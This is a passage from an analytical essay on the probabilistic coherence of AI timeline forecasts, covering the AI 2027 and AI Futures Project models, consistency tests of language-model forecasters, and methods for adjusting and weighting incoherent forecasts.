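With b at 0.7, roughly its value in the 2025 model, that is 3.2T. With b at 1.2, the current median when only research taste improves, it is 26T. Growth in computing power shortens this considerably. Because b is uncertain, it varies between runs, and in the 38% of runs where it is below 1, progress can accelerate without more computing power.

### Coherence by counting

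Here are five invented runs:

| Run | AC | SAR | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| 2 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 3 | 2029 | 2031 | 2036 |
| 4 | 2032 | 2033 | 2035 |
| 5 | 2040 | 2046 | never |

Three of the five runs reach AC by 2030, so its probability is 60%. Two runs reach ASI by then, so its probability is 40%. Both of those are among the three runs that reach AC by 2030, so the conditional probability is 67%, and 60% × 67% is 40%. The product rule holds because every figure comes from counting the same runs. No run reaches ASI before AC, so ASI can never be more likely than AC by any date. Both results still hold if a milestone never arrives in some runs.

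These figures would be just as coherent if all the dates were 20 years later. The simulation prevents contradictions between forecasts for different milestones, but it doesn't make its inputs accurate. It also can't show whether fast progress to AC is correlated with fast progress afterwards.

Modelers have to decide how the steps depend on each other. Lifland and Jurkovic drew their gaps with a positive correlation because they thought the difficulties probably go together. The current model correlates the inputs for coding with those for research taste, so b is below the 2025 model's median in 35% of the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, compared with 17% of all runs.

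Kokotajlo isn't sure this correlation is right. If AC arrives late, companies will have far more computing power by then, so the later steps might go extremely fast. Both views produce coherent forecasts, but they give very different chances of ASI soon after a late AC.

### Titotal's critique

In 2025, the blogger titotal published a long critique of the *AI 2027* timeline model, mainly of the option in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, any number of doublings takes at most 45 months in total, so the time horizon becomes infinite by December 2028 almost regardless of the other inputs. Starting from a time horizon of 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes delays the superhuman coder by less than four months, compared with over two years if the doubling time is constant. Titotal argued that there was little evidence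 for such a curve and that very different curves fitted the same few data points.

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, crediting another critic, Peter Johnson. In the revision, the chance of shrinking doubling times started lower and rose as time horizons grew. A larger change allowed for diminishing returns to research, which alone moved the first method's median 13 months later. In reply to titotal, Lifland apologized for not announcing the revision and pointed out that the revised models, with medians of 2029 and 2030, still gave a superhuman coder a 25–40% chance by the end of 2027. The team maintained that its forecast was the best available and challenged critics to produce a better one.

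In December 2025 the team reported a bug. In one example, AI should have been speeding up research 1.87 times at the halfway point to the superhuman coder, but the code used 3.06 times. The bug had made the second method's median about nine months too early. The new model's forecast for the superhuman coder was December 2031, five years later than the first method's forecast with shrinking doubling times. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI's help with research, and one each to updated inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments.

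The forecast moved by five years, although no version broke a rule of probability. It also remained sensitive to the assumed shape of the trend. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one input of the new model, how much easier or harder each doubling gets, can move the forecast for AC from 2028 to 2049.

### Coding speed-up and revenue

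In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) accepted much of this objection in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They wrote that it isn't clear which time horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does, and they added two other ways to estimate when an AC will arrive.

The first uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at leading companies. A simplified version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an AC. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

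| Input changed | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, not 5 | November 2027 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32, not 20 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, not 2 | Spring 2030 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound because it comes from a METR study, and METR thought that study's estimates were too low. The range is still much narrower than the 21 years between METR's two dates. But these inputs also depend on judgment. The 3.5-month doubling time, for example, comes from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own productivity.

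The second new method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results, so the modelers extend that relationship to the revenue they would expect when an AC arrives. Each forecaster then weights the three methods and combines their runs. The median dates for AC were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

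Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three methods gave similar dates. But the same person had chosen the inputs for all of them, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would have been. Progress soon turned out to be faster than any of the three forecasters had expected.

### The November 2026 update

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with most of the speed-up due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

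They responded partly by filtering, which meant keeping the model and its inputs, discarding the runs that didn't match the 1.7 figure and basing the forecast on the rest. The median for SAR became February 2027. Filtering keeps a forecast coherent because the milestones in each remaining run are still in order. Simpler extrapolations gave later dates, mostly between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now thought SAR likely in 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

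A result that was very unlikely under a model is also evidence against the model. Suppose someone was 80% sure that the August model was sound, and that the observed speed-up had a 4% chance under that model and a 20% chance under the alternatives. Their confidence in the model should then fall to 44%. The filtered runs come from the tail of the model's distribution, where the inputs have been tested least. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about why the model was wrong, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

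How much a change in the forecast for one milestone affects later ones depends on how the steps are linked. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and doesn't show that automated research will quickly lead to TED-AI. People with long timelines usually doubt this step, for example because data from other fields may be slow to collect. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the evidence strongly supports shorter timelines and moderately supports an acceleration to superintelligence once AI research is automated.

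Davidson's argument is about the feedback loop in AI research, so it doesn't address Tadepalli's doubt about data from other fields. The AI Futures Model translates faster research into general ability with a conversion that its team calls very rough. A forecaster who shares Tadepalli's doubt could move SAR earlier and lengthen the gap to TED-AI without being inconsistent.

### Adjusting the output by judgment

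The forecasters all adjust the model's output for what it leaves out, which can bring back the inconsistencies that the simulation removed. Suppose the model gives AC a 70% chance by 2030 and TED-AI 62%. A forecaster who distrusts the model and lowers AC to 60%, but forgets to adjust TED-AI, now gives the harder milestone a higher chance than the easier one.

Lifland made more careful adjustments in December 2025, moving the median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032 because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data. Lifland also raised the chance that ASI follows AC within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model ignores the automation of hardware research and production. The two changes move the ASI date in opposite directions. The adjusted numbers leave open the chance that AC arrives by mid-2032 and ASI follows within three years, which could be anything from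 10% to 50%. It is 30% if the two are independent, and the model's own correlation would make it higher.

Halstead avoided this problem in August 2026 by adjusting whole runs. The model gave AC a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which Halstead thought too confident and cut to 60% and 80%. In effect, each run gets a new weight that depends on when its AC arrives:

| AC arrives | Share of runs | Share wanted | Weight |
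|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| 2030 to 2034 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 2035 or later | 10% | 20% | 2 |

Each run keeps its own date for TED-AI, so the new weights change both forecasts together and the result stays coherent.

Halstead also edited the runs themselves to allow for automated hardware research. For each run, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* draws a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, for the time between AC and TED-AI. This cap can't put TED-AI before AC, but it can put TED-AI before SAR. If SAR comes four years after AC in a run and the cap is two years, SAR's date has to move as well. Anyone who publishes all three milestones would need to apply the cap to both SAR and TED-AI.

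Kokotajlo made another coherent adjustment by stretching the whole timeline. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Slowing every event by the same factor keeps the events in order, but it assumes that later steps will be delayed in the same proportion as early ones.

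### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The April 2025 forecast assumed no large catastrophe, no supply-chain disruption and no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves. But Lifland and Jurkovic also published an overall forecast that was supposed to allow for geopolitics. In August 2026 the team admitted that its documents had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, while some forecasters had explicitly assumed none. Since then, the forecasts have assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

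The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the same update urges an industry-wide pause. Its authors are therefore trying to make their own condition false. To use the figures as plain probabilities, a reader has to add the chance of a slowdown:

P(TED-AI) = P(no slowdown) × P(TED-AI given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(TED-AI given a slowdown).

A 20% chance of a slowdown that rules out TED-AI before 2028 lowers the 35–65% range to 28–52%. Mowshowitz (2026), who puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that collective action by companies or governments would lengthen the timelines.

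Chaining forecasts that assume different conditions gives misleading results. If someone takes the date for SAR from the AI Futures Project and the date for general AI from Metaculus, the gap between them partly reflects the chance of a slowdown, which only the Metaculus forecast allows for. It would look as if forecasters expected a long wait after SAR, even if they expected almost none. A slowdown is also more likely in futures where progress is fast enough to alarm governments, so using the same slowdown probability for every future would make early dates look too likely.

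### The most likely year and the median

Many readers took *AI 2027* as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. The project said in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 had been its most likely year, and that its medians were somewhat later. Lifland's forecasts for the superhuman coder show the difference:

| Model | Median | Most likely year |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, April 2025 | August 2027 | 2026 |
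| Time horizons, May 2025 | February 2029 | 2027 |
| Research tasks and gaps, April 2025 | December 2028 | 2027 |
| Research tasks and gaps, May 2025 | March 2030 | 2027 or 2028 |

The most likely year comes before the median year because the forecasts have a long tail of late dates. For example, a forecaster might give a milestone 5% for 2025, 13% for 2026, 17% for 2027, 12% for 2028, 9% for 2029 and less for each later year. The most likely year is then 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 35%, and it doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

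Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* made this distinction from the start. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, explained there that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, that the others' medians were later still, and that readers might think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The title was easier to remember than these qualifications. On the forum post *My AI predictions for 2027*, a team member told a critic who looked forward to gloating at Christmas 2027 that the whole team also expected longer timelines than 2027. When the December 2025 model gave later dates, some media reports presented this as a retreat from a confident prediction. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the project explained in January 2026 that it had never been confident of AGI in 2027. By November 2026, its median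 for SAR was in 2027.

Reporting each milestone's most likely year is also a poor way to summarize a chain, because those years can fall in the wrong order. Suppose 30% of runs have AC in 2027 and ASI in 2028, and 40% have AC in 2030 and ASI spread evenly over 2031 to 2034. The other 30% have both milestones spread thinly over later decades. AC's most likely year is then 2030 and ASI's is 2028, although AC comes first in every run.

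Adding up the most likely gaps between milestones doesn't necessarily give the most likely total time. For example, suppose each of three milestones follows an independent, exponentially distributed gap with a median of two years. The most likely length of each gap is zero, where its probability density is highest. A story that used the most likely length for every gap would have all three milestones arrive immediately, but the most likely total is 5.8 years.

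## Consistency tests of AI models as forecasters

A language model, unlike a simulation model, answers each question separately, so its answers about general AI and superintelligence may be inconsistent.

Language models are easier to test for consistency than people. Someone who has just given general AI a 30% chance will remember that answer when the next question is about superintelligence. Tversky and Kahneman avoided this problem in Istanbul by putting the questions to separate groups, but then couldn't show that any individual was inconsistent. A researcher can ask the same language model both questions in separate sessions, with no record of one in the other, and can repeat this thousands of times.

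Coherence tests also avoid the long wait for outcomes. Suppose the right probability for a type of event is 70%. A forecaster who always says 60% has a Brier score only 0.01 worse on average than one who says 70%, while luck moves the difference on each question by about 0.09. It therefore takes roughly 340 resolved questions to show reliably that the 60% forecaster is worse. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 and look up the answers in January 2026. This method works for events a few months away, but forecasts about 2040 can't be checked this way yet.

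### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by a bettor's largest guaranteed profit on stakes of up to one dollar in total:

profit = max over b of [ min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ × (xᵢ − pᵢ) ], where Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The stake bᵢ is negative for a bet against the event.

Suppose a model gives an earlier milestone, A, a 30% chance and a later one, B, a 45% chance, although B entails A. The best bets are half a ticket on A and half a ticket against B:

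| Bet | Neither happens | Only A happens | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy half a ticket on A | −0.150 | +0.350 | +0.350 |
| Sell half a ticket on B | +0.225 | +0.225 | −0.275 |
| Total | +0.075 | +0.575 | +0.075 |

The guaranteed profit is 0.075. It always equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, measured by the answer that moves the most. Here, the nearest coherent forecast puts both probabilities at 37.5%, which moves each by 0.075. A profit of 0.2 means that at least one answer has to move by 20 percentage points or more to make the forecast coherent.

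The profit can look small when a contradiction involves several answers. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to two neighboring ranges and 81.67% to the combined range. The combined probability is 3.3 points higher than the sum of the other two, but the bettor has to divide the dollar among three bets and makes only 1.1 cents.

### Fourteen questions about one number

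Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on stock prices. Each model saw a stock's last 60 daily returns, usually without the company's name, and forecast the next day's return. The researchers divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 combinations other than "none" and "all four", each in a separate session. They used 100 stock-days, with two stocks on each of 50 dates in late 2025. The study, including its variations, collected 365,100 answers.

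The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. But the more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Memorization may have raised this correlation. Several of the models had training data from after the test dates, which may have included some of the returns. A model that has memorized the right answers is both coherent and accurate. This isn't a concern for GPT-OSS-120B, which came out before the test period.

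Incoherence rose when the questions linked two stocks or several days. Part of this increase is automatic, because adding questions can never lower the guaranteed profit. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of eight questions with more and fewer logical links. In the more tightly linked sets, some answers had to add up exactly. For example, the chance that Monday's return falls in a given range must equal the chance that both Monday's and Tuesday's do, plus the chance that only Monday's does. Linking two days in this way raised the average guaranteed profit by 0.0021, about as much as the entire guaranteed profit for GPT-OSS-120B on the basic 14 questions. Forecasts in a milestone chain must add up in the same way, with P(A) equal to P(A and B) plus P(A and not B).

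### Changing how the question is asked

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the wording for GPT-OSS-120B, which they chose partly because it had seemed especially coherent in early trials:

| Change | Effect on guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| Show how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count these itself, then use judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
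| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
| Ask all 14 questions together | Almost zero |
| Average five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant personal remark | Usually higher, by up to about ten times |

The instruction to count may have backfired because the model had to count again in each session and could make different mistakes each time. Headlines leave even more to interpretation. The model may give bad news more weight in a session about a large fall than in one about a rise.

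When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions at once, the remaining incoherence was about what rounding would produce. This shows that the model can apply the rules when it sees all the questions. But it could be adjusting later answers to fit earlier ones, so the result doesn't show that it has one settled view of the stock. Andrews and Sarkar also don't expect ordinary users to ask for forecasts this way.

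Averaging can't raise the guaranteed profit, and it removes random errors. If one session gives A 30% and B 45%, and another gives them the reverse, both average 37.5%, which is coherent. But GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five attempts 95% of the time, so there was little randomness to remove. Its errors mostly come from how each question is worded, whereas errors in Costello and Watts's model of human judgment come from randomly misreading memories.

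The most harmful remarks were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a stated gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Even a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70% raised incoherence. One possible reason is that every answer shifts toward 70%. If an event and its opposite have probabilities of 40% and 60%, and both answers move a fifth of the way to 70%, they become 46% and 62%, which add up to 108%.

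### Tests of conditional forecasts

Most milestone chains contain conditional probabilities, which Andrews and Sarkar didn't ask for. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked for them in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They tested models against ten rules, including P(A) × P(B|A) = P(A and B) and the version with three events. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview, all from 2024 and now outdated.

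The researchers used two measures of inconsistency. One is again a guaranteed profit, but the bettor trades against a market whose prices move with each trade. For the product rule, with a standing for P(A) × P(B|A) and b for P(A and B), the profit is

−2 ln(√(ab) + √((1−a)(1−b))).

A set of answers fails if the profit is at least 0.01, which is about what a model would lose by giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The forecaster from the first section, who gave 0.60 for A, 0.50 for B given A and 0.45 for both, would lose 0.024 and fail. This measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. If the steps multiply to 1% but the direct answer is 5%, the loss is 0.016, more than in the example with 50% and 60%. By Andrews and Sarkar's measure, which counts every percentage point the same, that example's ten-point gap would be worse than this four-point gap. The stricter treatment suits the last links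 of a milestone chain, where probabilities are often small.

The other measure is based on a hypothetical forecaster who simulates the world 400 times and reports how often each event happens. It is the number of standard deviations the model's answers are from agreement, given the random error such a forecaster would have.

Paleka and colleagues compared both measures with the models' Brier scores on 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions based on news articles, all of which resolved in mid-2024. They also tested GPT-4o on questions about events up to 2028, which had no outcomes yet. The results for the profit measure include:

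| Rule | Correlation with Brier score, platform questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions | GPT-4o's failure rate, 2028 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | 49% |
| If B entails A, P(B) ≤ P(A) | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 66% |
| The same for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | 65% |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

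A positive correlation means that the less consistent models were also less accurate. Consistency with the rules for chains of events predicted accuracy best. For comparison, the models' error rates on a college-level knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The exact figures are uncertain because the study covered only about 15 combinations of model and prompt, and the researchers excluded some of these for doing worse than random guessing.

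GPT-4o rarely put two events in the wrong order, but the probabilities in its chains usually didn't multiply correctly. The entailment rule is easier to pass because a model that gives A 40% and B 10% can be off by 20 points on either answer without breaking it, while the product rule requires an exact match.

Small errors can also build up along a chain. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a known result about chains of inference. If the starting claim has a 10% chance of being false, and each of five further steps relies on a premise with a 3% chance of being false, the conclusion has at most a 25% chance of being false. If the model's answers also slip by one percentage point at each step, the limit rises to 30%. Someone who checked each step separately would find five one-point errors and could miss that they add up to five points at the end.

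### Why coherent models tend to be more accurate

Incoherence always reduces accuracy, because replacing a set of incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent set, measured by the sum of squared changes, improves the total Brier score however the questions resolve. For example, if a model gives 30% and 45% to two equivalent questions, changing both to 37.5% lowers the sum of the squared errors by at least 0.011.

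The guaranteed gain is small, however. A model with a profit of 0.2 on 14 questions might improve its average Brier score by as little as 0.003, while the scores of Andrews and Sarkar's models spanned a range of 0.019. Most of the link between coherence and accuracy could therefore exist because better models do better at both, which Paleka and colleagues accept as part of the explanation.

The guarantee also covers only the total for the whole set, so a correction can make some answers worse. Paleka and colleagues found this when they tried a repair. Their program asked GPT-4o mini each question and its opposite, then adjusted the answer so that the two agreed. After four rounds, the failure rate for opposites fell from 43% to 9%. But the failure rate for the product rule rose from 88% to 96%, and the Brier score on the original questions worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Doing the same with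 paraphrased questions improved the score to 0.175. The researchers concluded that the repairs didn't reliably improve accuracy.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, had more success. It tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions from May to July 2026, along with related questions written by another model. The model's probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%, and its probabilities for a full list of alternatives were off by about 47 points. The model was again more consistent on nested questions. On average, it rated the harder event in each neighboring pair as more likely than the easier one by less than two points, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero.

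Moving GPT-5.1's answers to the nearest coherent set improved its Brier score by only 2.8%. Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and reconcile them, which improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was 2.7%, so most of the gain came from working out which answer to change.

Training a model to be coherent can also hide its mistakes. Dragonevskiy trained small language models against a program that placed bets to exploit their contradictions. In one experiment, half of the training runs ended with uninformative answers. In a later one, the largest model was almost perfectly coherent but nearly certain about most questions.

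### Forecasts of AI milestones

There seems to be no published coherence test on AI milestones. The closest experiment is probably *AI Predicts AGI* (2024), in which 16 models estimated the chance of AGI by 2030. Their answers ranged from 3% to 47.6%, with a median of 12.5%, but each model was asked only one question, so the experiment can't show whether any model contradicted itself. The AI company Opper published an answer in which the model Qwen 3 235B forecast weak AGI around 2028, AGI around 2035 and superintelligence around 2045. These dates are in the right order, but the model gave all three in one answer, and Andrews and Sarkar found almost no incoherence in forecasts given that way.

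Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008 at all three horizons, almost four times as high as for the next day's return. The longer-range questions were worded differently, which may explain some of the increase. They were still about stock returns, which have a long record that a model can learn from.

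AI milestones have no such record, so the size of the stock results is a poor guide to them. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that models' forecasting ability varies sharply with the subject and the wording of the prompt. The headline experiment suggests that forecasts about milestones will be more incoherent, since they depend heavily on news and argument. But when milestones differ greatly in difficulty, forecasts can be further off before their order reverses. Models will most likely do what GPT-4o did for 2028, putting events mostly in the right order but giving conditional probabilities that don't multiply correctly. A model exposed to Metaculus forecasts may also repeat their mismatched dates.

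These tests matter more now that people are paying for AI forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus analyses (2026), found that professional forecasters still beat individual AI systems as of May, but that the systems were improving steadily. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described a forecast from FutureSearch that took five minutes and cost $8. A system from another company, Preseen, had just finished third in a tournament against top human forecasters.

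The essay also reports these two systems' forecasts for a US–China treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. The essay questions both figures because such a treaty is unlike the events these systems have been tested on. Nobody can check the figures against an outcome yet, but a user could ask each system, in a new session, for the chance of any US–China treaty to slow AI. An answer lower than that system's original figure would be a contradiction. Few users will do this, and if one person asks about general AI and another about superintelligence, neither will see whether the two answers are consistent.

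## Ways of asking that reduce inconsistency

Anyone who can see all the answers to a set of linked questions can remove contradictions by coherence adjustment, which replaces inconsistent probabilities with the nearest consistent set. Survey designers and forecasting platforms can also ask questions in ways that produce fewer contradictions. Researchers have tested most of these methods only on subjects other than AI.

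### Moving answers to the nearest consistent set

Suppose a forecaster gives milestones A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 30% and 65% by 2035, and each milestone requires the one before it. C can't be likelier than B, so the two have to meet. Their average is 47.5%, but that is above A, so A has to join them. The nearest consistent set, with the smallest sum of squared changes, gives all three 45%. The total squared error falls whatever happens:

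| By 2035 | Error of the original answers | Error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| No milestone arrives | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Only A arrives | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| A and B arrive | 1.27 | 0.81 |
| All three arrive | 0.97 | 0.91 |

The three probabilities can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. Each possible future is also a point: (0,0,0) if nothing arrives, (1,0,0) if only A does, (1,1,0) if A and B do, and (1,1,1) if all three do. The total squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the future that happens. The consistent forecasts are the weighted averages of these four points, and they fill a solid pyramid. Because the pyramid is convex, moving an outside forecast to the nearest point in it brings the forecast closer to every corner, so the error falls whichever future happens. It falls by at least the square of the distance moved, which is 0.065 here (0.05² +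 0.15² + 0.20²).

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove a more general result for any scoring rule that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe. Under such a rule, for every inconsistent forecast there is a consistent one that scores better in all possible futures, and no consistent forecast can be beaten in this way.

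If no milestone arrives, the adjustment makes the forecasts for A and B worse, and the total error falls only because the forecast for C was so far off. If the 65% for C was a careless answer, the adjustment has made two good answers worse. An analyst who trusts A and B more can weight changes to them four times as heavily as changes to C, which gives 40% for A and 37% for both B and C. The total error, weighted the same way, then always falls.

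Conditional probabilities are harder to repair. The forecaster who lost 15 cents to a Dutch book gave A 60%, B given A 50%, and B 45%. The set that obeys the product rule with the smallest squared changes is about 65%, 56% and 36%. If both milestones happen, this set does worse than the original answers, with a total squared error of 0.73 instead of 0.71. A set of 65%, 57% and 37% does better than the original in every case, but minimizing the squared changes doesn't find it. Surveys can avoid the problem by asking for the probabilities of "A and B" and "A without B", which only have to add up to the probability of A.

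### Adjusting and weighting a group

A group's averages can be inconsistent even if no member is, because people skip questions. Suppose Ida gives A 30% and skips B, which requires A. Omar gives A 70% and B 60%. The averages are then 50% for A and 60% for B. In *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008) developed a method for such groups, including those whose members contradict themselves. The underlying principle, which *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) credits to Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi, is to choose the one consistent set of probabilities closest to everyone's answers. Here it gives both milestones 53%, the average of the three answers.

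*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested adjustment on 50 British intelligence analysts. Each analyst read about a captive from an invented region with four tribes, and judged how likely the captive was to belong to each. The analysts knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 traits were in it. Assuming the traits were independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities calculated from this information were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

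Half of the analysts had just learned a technique that intelligence agencies recommend, in which they rate every piece of evidence against every hypothesis. Their four probabilities added up to 177% on average, compared with 154% for the other half, but this difference could be due to chance. Both groups' totals were close to 100% when they judged only whether the captive was from a friendly or a hostile tribe, as support theory predicts.

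The adjustment subtracted the same amount from each answer unless that would have made one negative. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This reduced the analysts' average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points.

Much of this gain didn't depend on what the analysts knew. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted random numbers in the same way, the average error fell from 33 points to 21, about the same proportional drop. The rule that the four probabilities add up to 100% is information about the problem that the analysts hadn't used. A survey that splits the arrival of general AI into periods could use the same rule, as long as one of its options is "never".

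The size of the adjustment also shows how inconsistent each person was, so an analyst can give consistent people more weight. Mandel and colleagues gave each person a weight of e^(−5d), where d is the distance between the original and adjusted answers. A consistent person got a weight of 1, someone who answered 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% got 0.61, and someone who gave each of the four tribes 50% got 0.08. The weighted averages were slightly less accurate than unweighted ones.

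Others have found that it helps to give more weight to forecasters whose probabilities are more coherent. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) combined this weighting with adjusting the forecasts to make them coherent, and improved on a simple average by up to 30%. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) found that weighted adjustment beat unweighted adjustment on forecasts of the 2008 US election from about 16,000 people. The version in *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting* (Olson and Karvetski, 2013) needed only two extra judgments for each question of interest. The method is attractive for AI milestones because it needs no record of past accuracy, and nobody has a track record on them.

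### Whether coherent people are more accurate

Giving more weight to coherent forecasters helps only if they tend to be more accurate. Early studies found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues) argues that those studies were too small and used a measure of incoherence in which opposite errors canceled out. It cites later studies that did find a link, including one on predicting the winner of the 2011 baseball championship. In another, superforecasters did better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence.

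Collins and colleagues also reanalyzed two older experiments. In one, by Karvetski and colleagues, 58 students judged four linked statements on each of 60 topics. For one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Weighting people by their coherence on a topic cut the error by up to 21.4% compared with a plain average.

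The gains were larger when all the other topics came between the linked statements than when the statements came one after another. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will give consistent answers without trying, but people who don't know can also be consistent if the statements are next to each other and the conflict is obvious. Asking linked questions together therefore makes people more coherent, but that coherence is weaker evidence of knowledge.

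In the other experiment, 2,858 people tried to work out missing probabilities from statistics about two imaginary species of turtle. Weighting cut the error by up to 38.0%. Here people could calculate the right answers from the statistics using the rules of probability, so a person who applied the rules correctly was both coherent and accurate.

AI milestones don't fit either case well, because nobody already knows the date of superintelligence or can calculate it from given statistics. Collins and colleagues expect forecasting to depend on both having the relevant facts and combining them properly. But they also found that coherence on other topics did little to predict accuracy on a given general-knowledge topic. An expert who is consistent about chips may know no more than others about how society will respond to AGI.

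Forecasters can also be coherent by answering 50% to every question. Four people in the turtle experiments did this, and their answers were perfectly consistent but wrong by about 25 points. Larger groups were more likely to include such a person, and the strongest weighting then gave that person a lot of influence. Giving every milestone in a chain a 50% chance also breaks no entailment rule. A conditional question would reveal the inconsistency, because 50% for A and 50% for B given A imply 25% for B, not 50%.

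### Splitting a question into parts

Decomposition means estimating the parts of a hard question and combining them. For example, a forecaster could estimate AI's electricity use by multiplying the number of chips, the power each one draws and the hours it runs. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected this to help only with extreme and uncertain quantities, such as very large numbers that people have little feeling for. When they reanalyzed two published studies, decomposition improved accuracy on nine problems of this kind but not on six others. In their own experiments, with ten more problems, it helped with extreme and uncertain values but often made other estimates less accurate.

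If a person already has a reasonable idea of the total, splitting replaces one decent estimate with several guesses. For a chain of milestones, the closest equivalent to an extreme quantity is a very small probability, such as the chance of a particular catastrophe after superintelligence. Splitting also worked better for unlikely steps in the noise model. But MacGregor and Armstrong could compare answers with known quantities, and nobody has been able to do that for AI milestones.

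A question can also be split into scenarios instead of steps. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) studies this method, in which people make an estimate for each of several possible conditions and weight it by the condition's probability. For example:

| AI progress to 2030 | Probability | Chance of superintelligence by 2035 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
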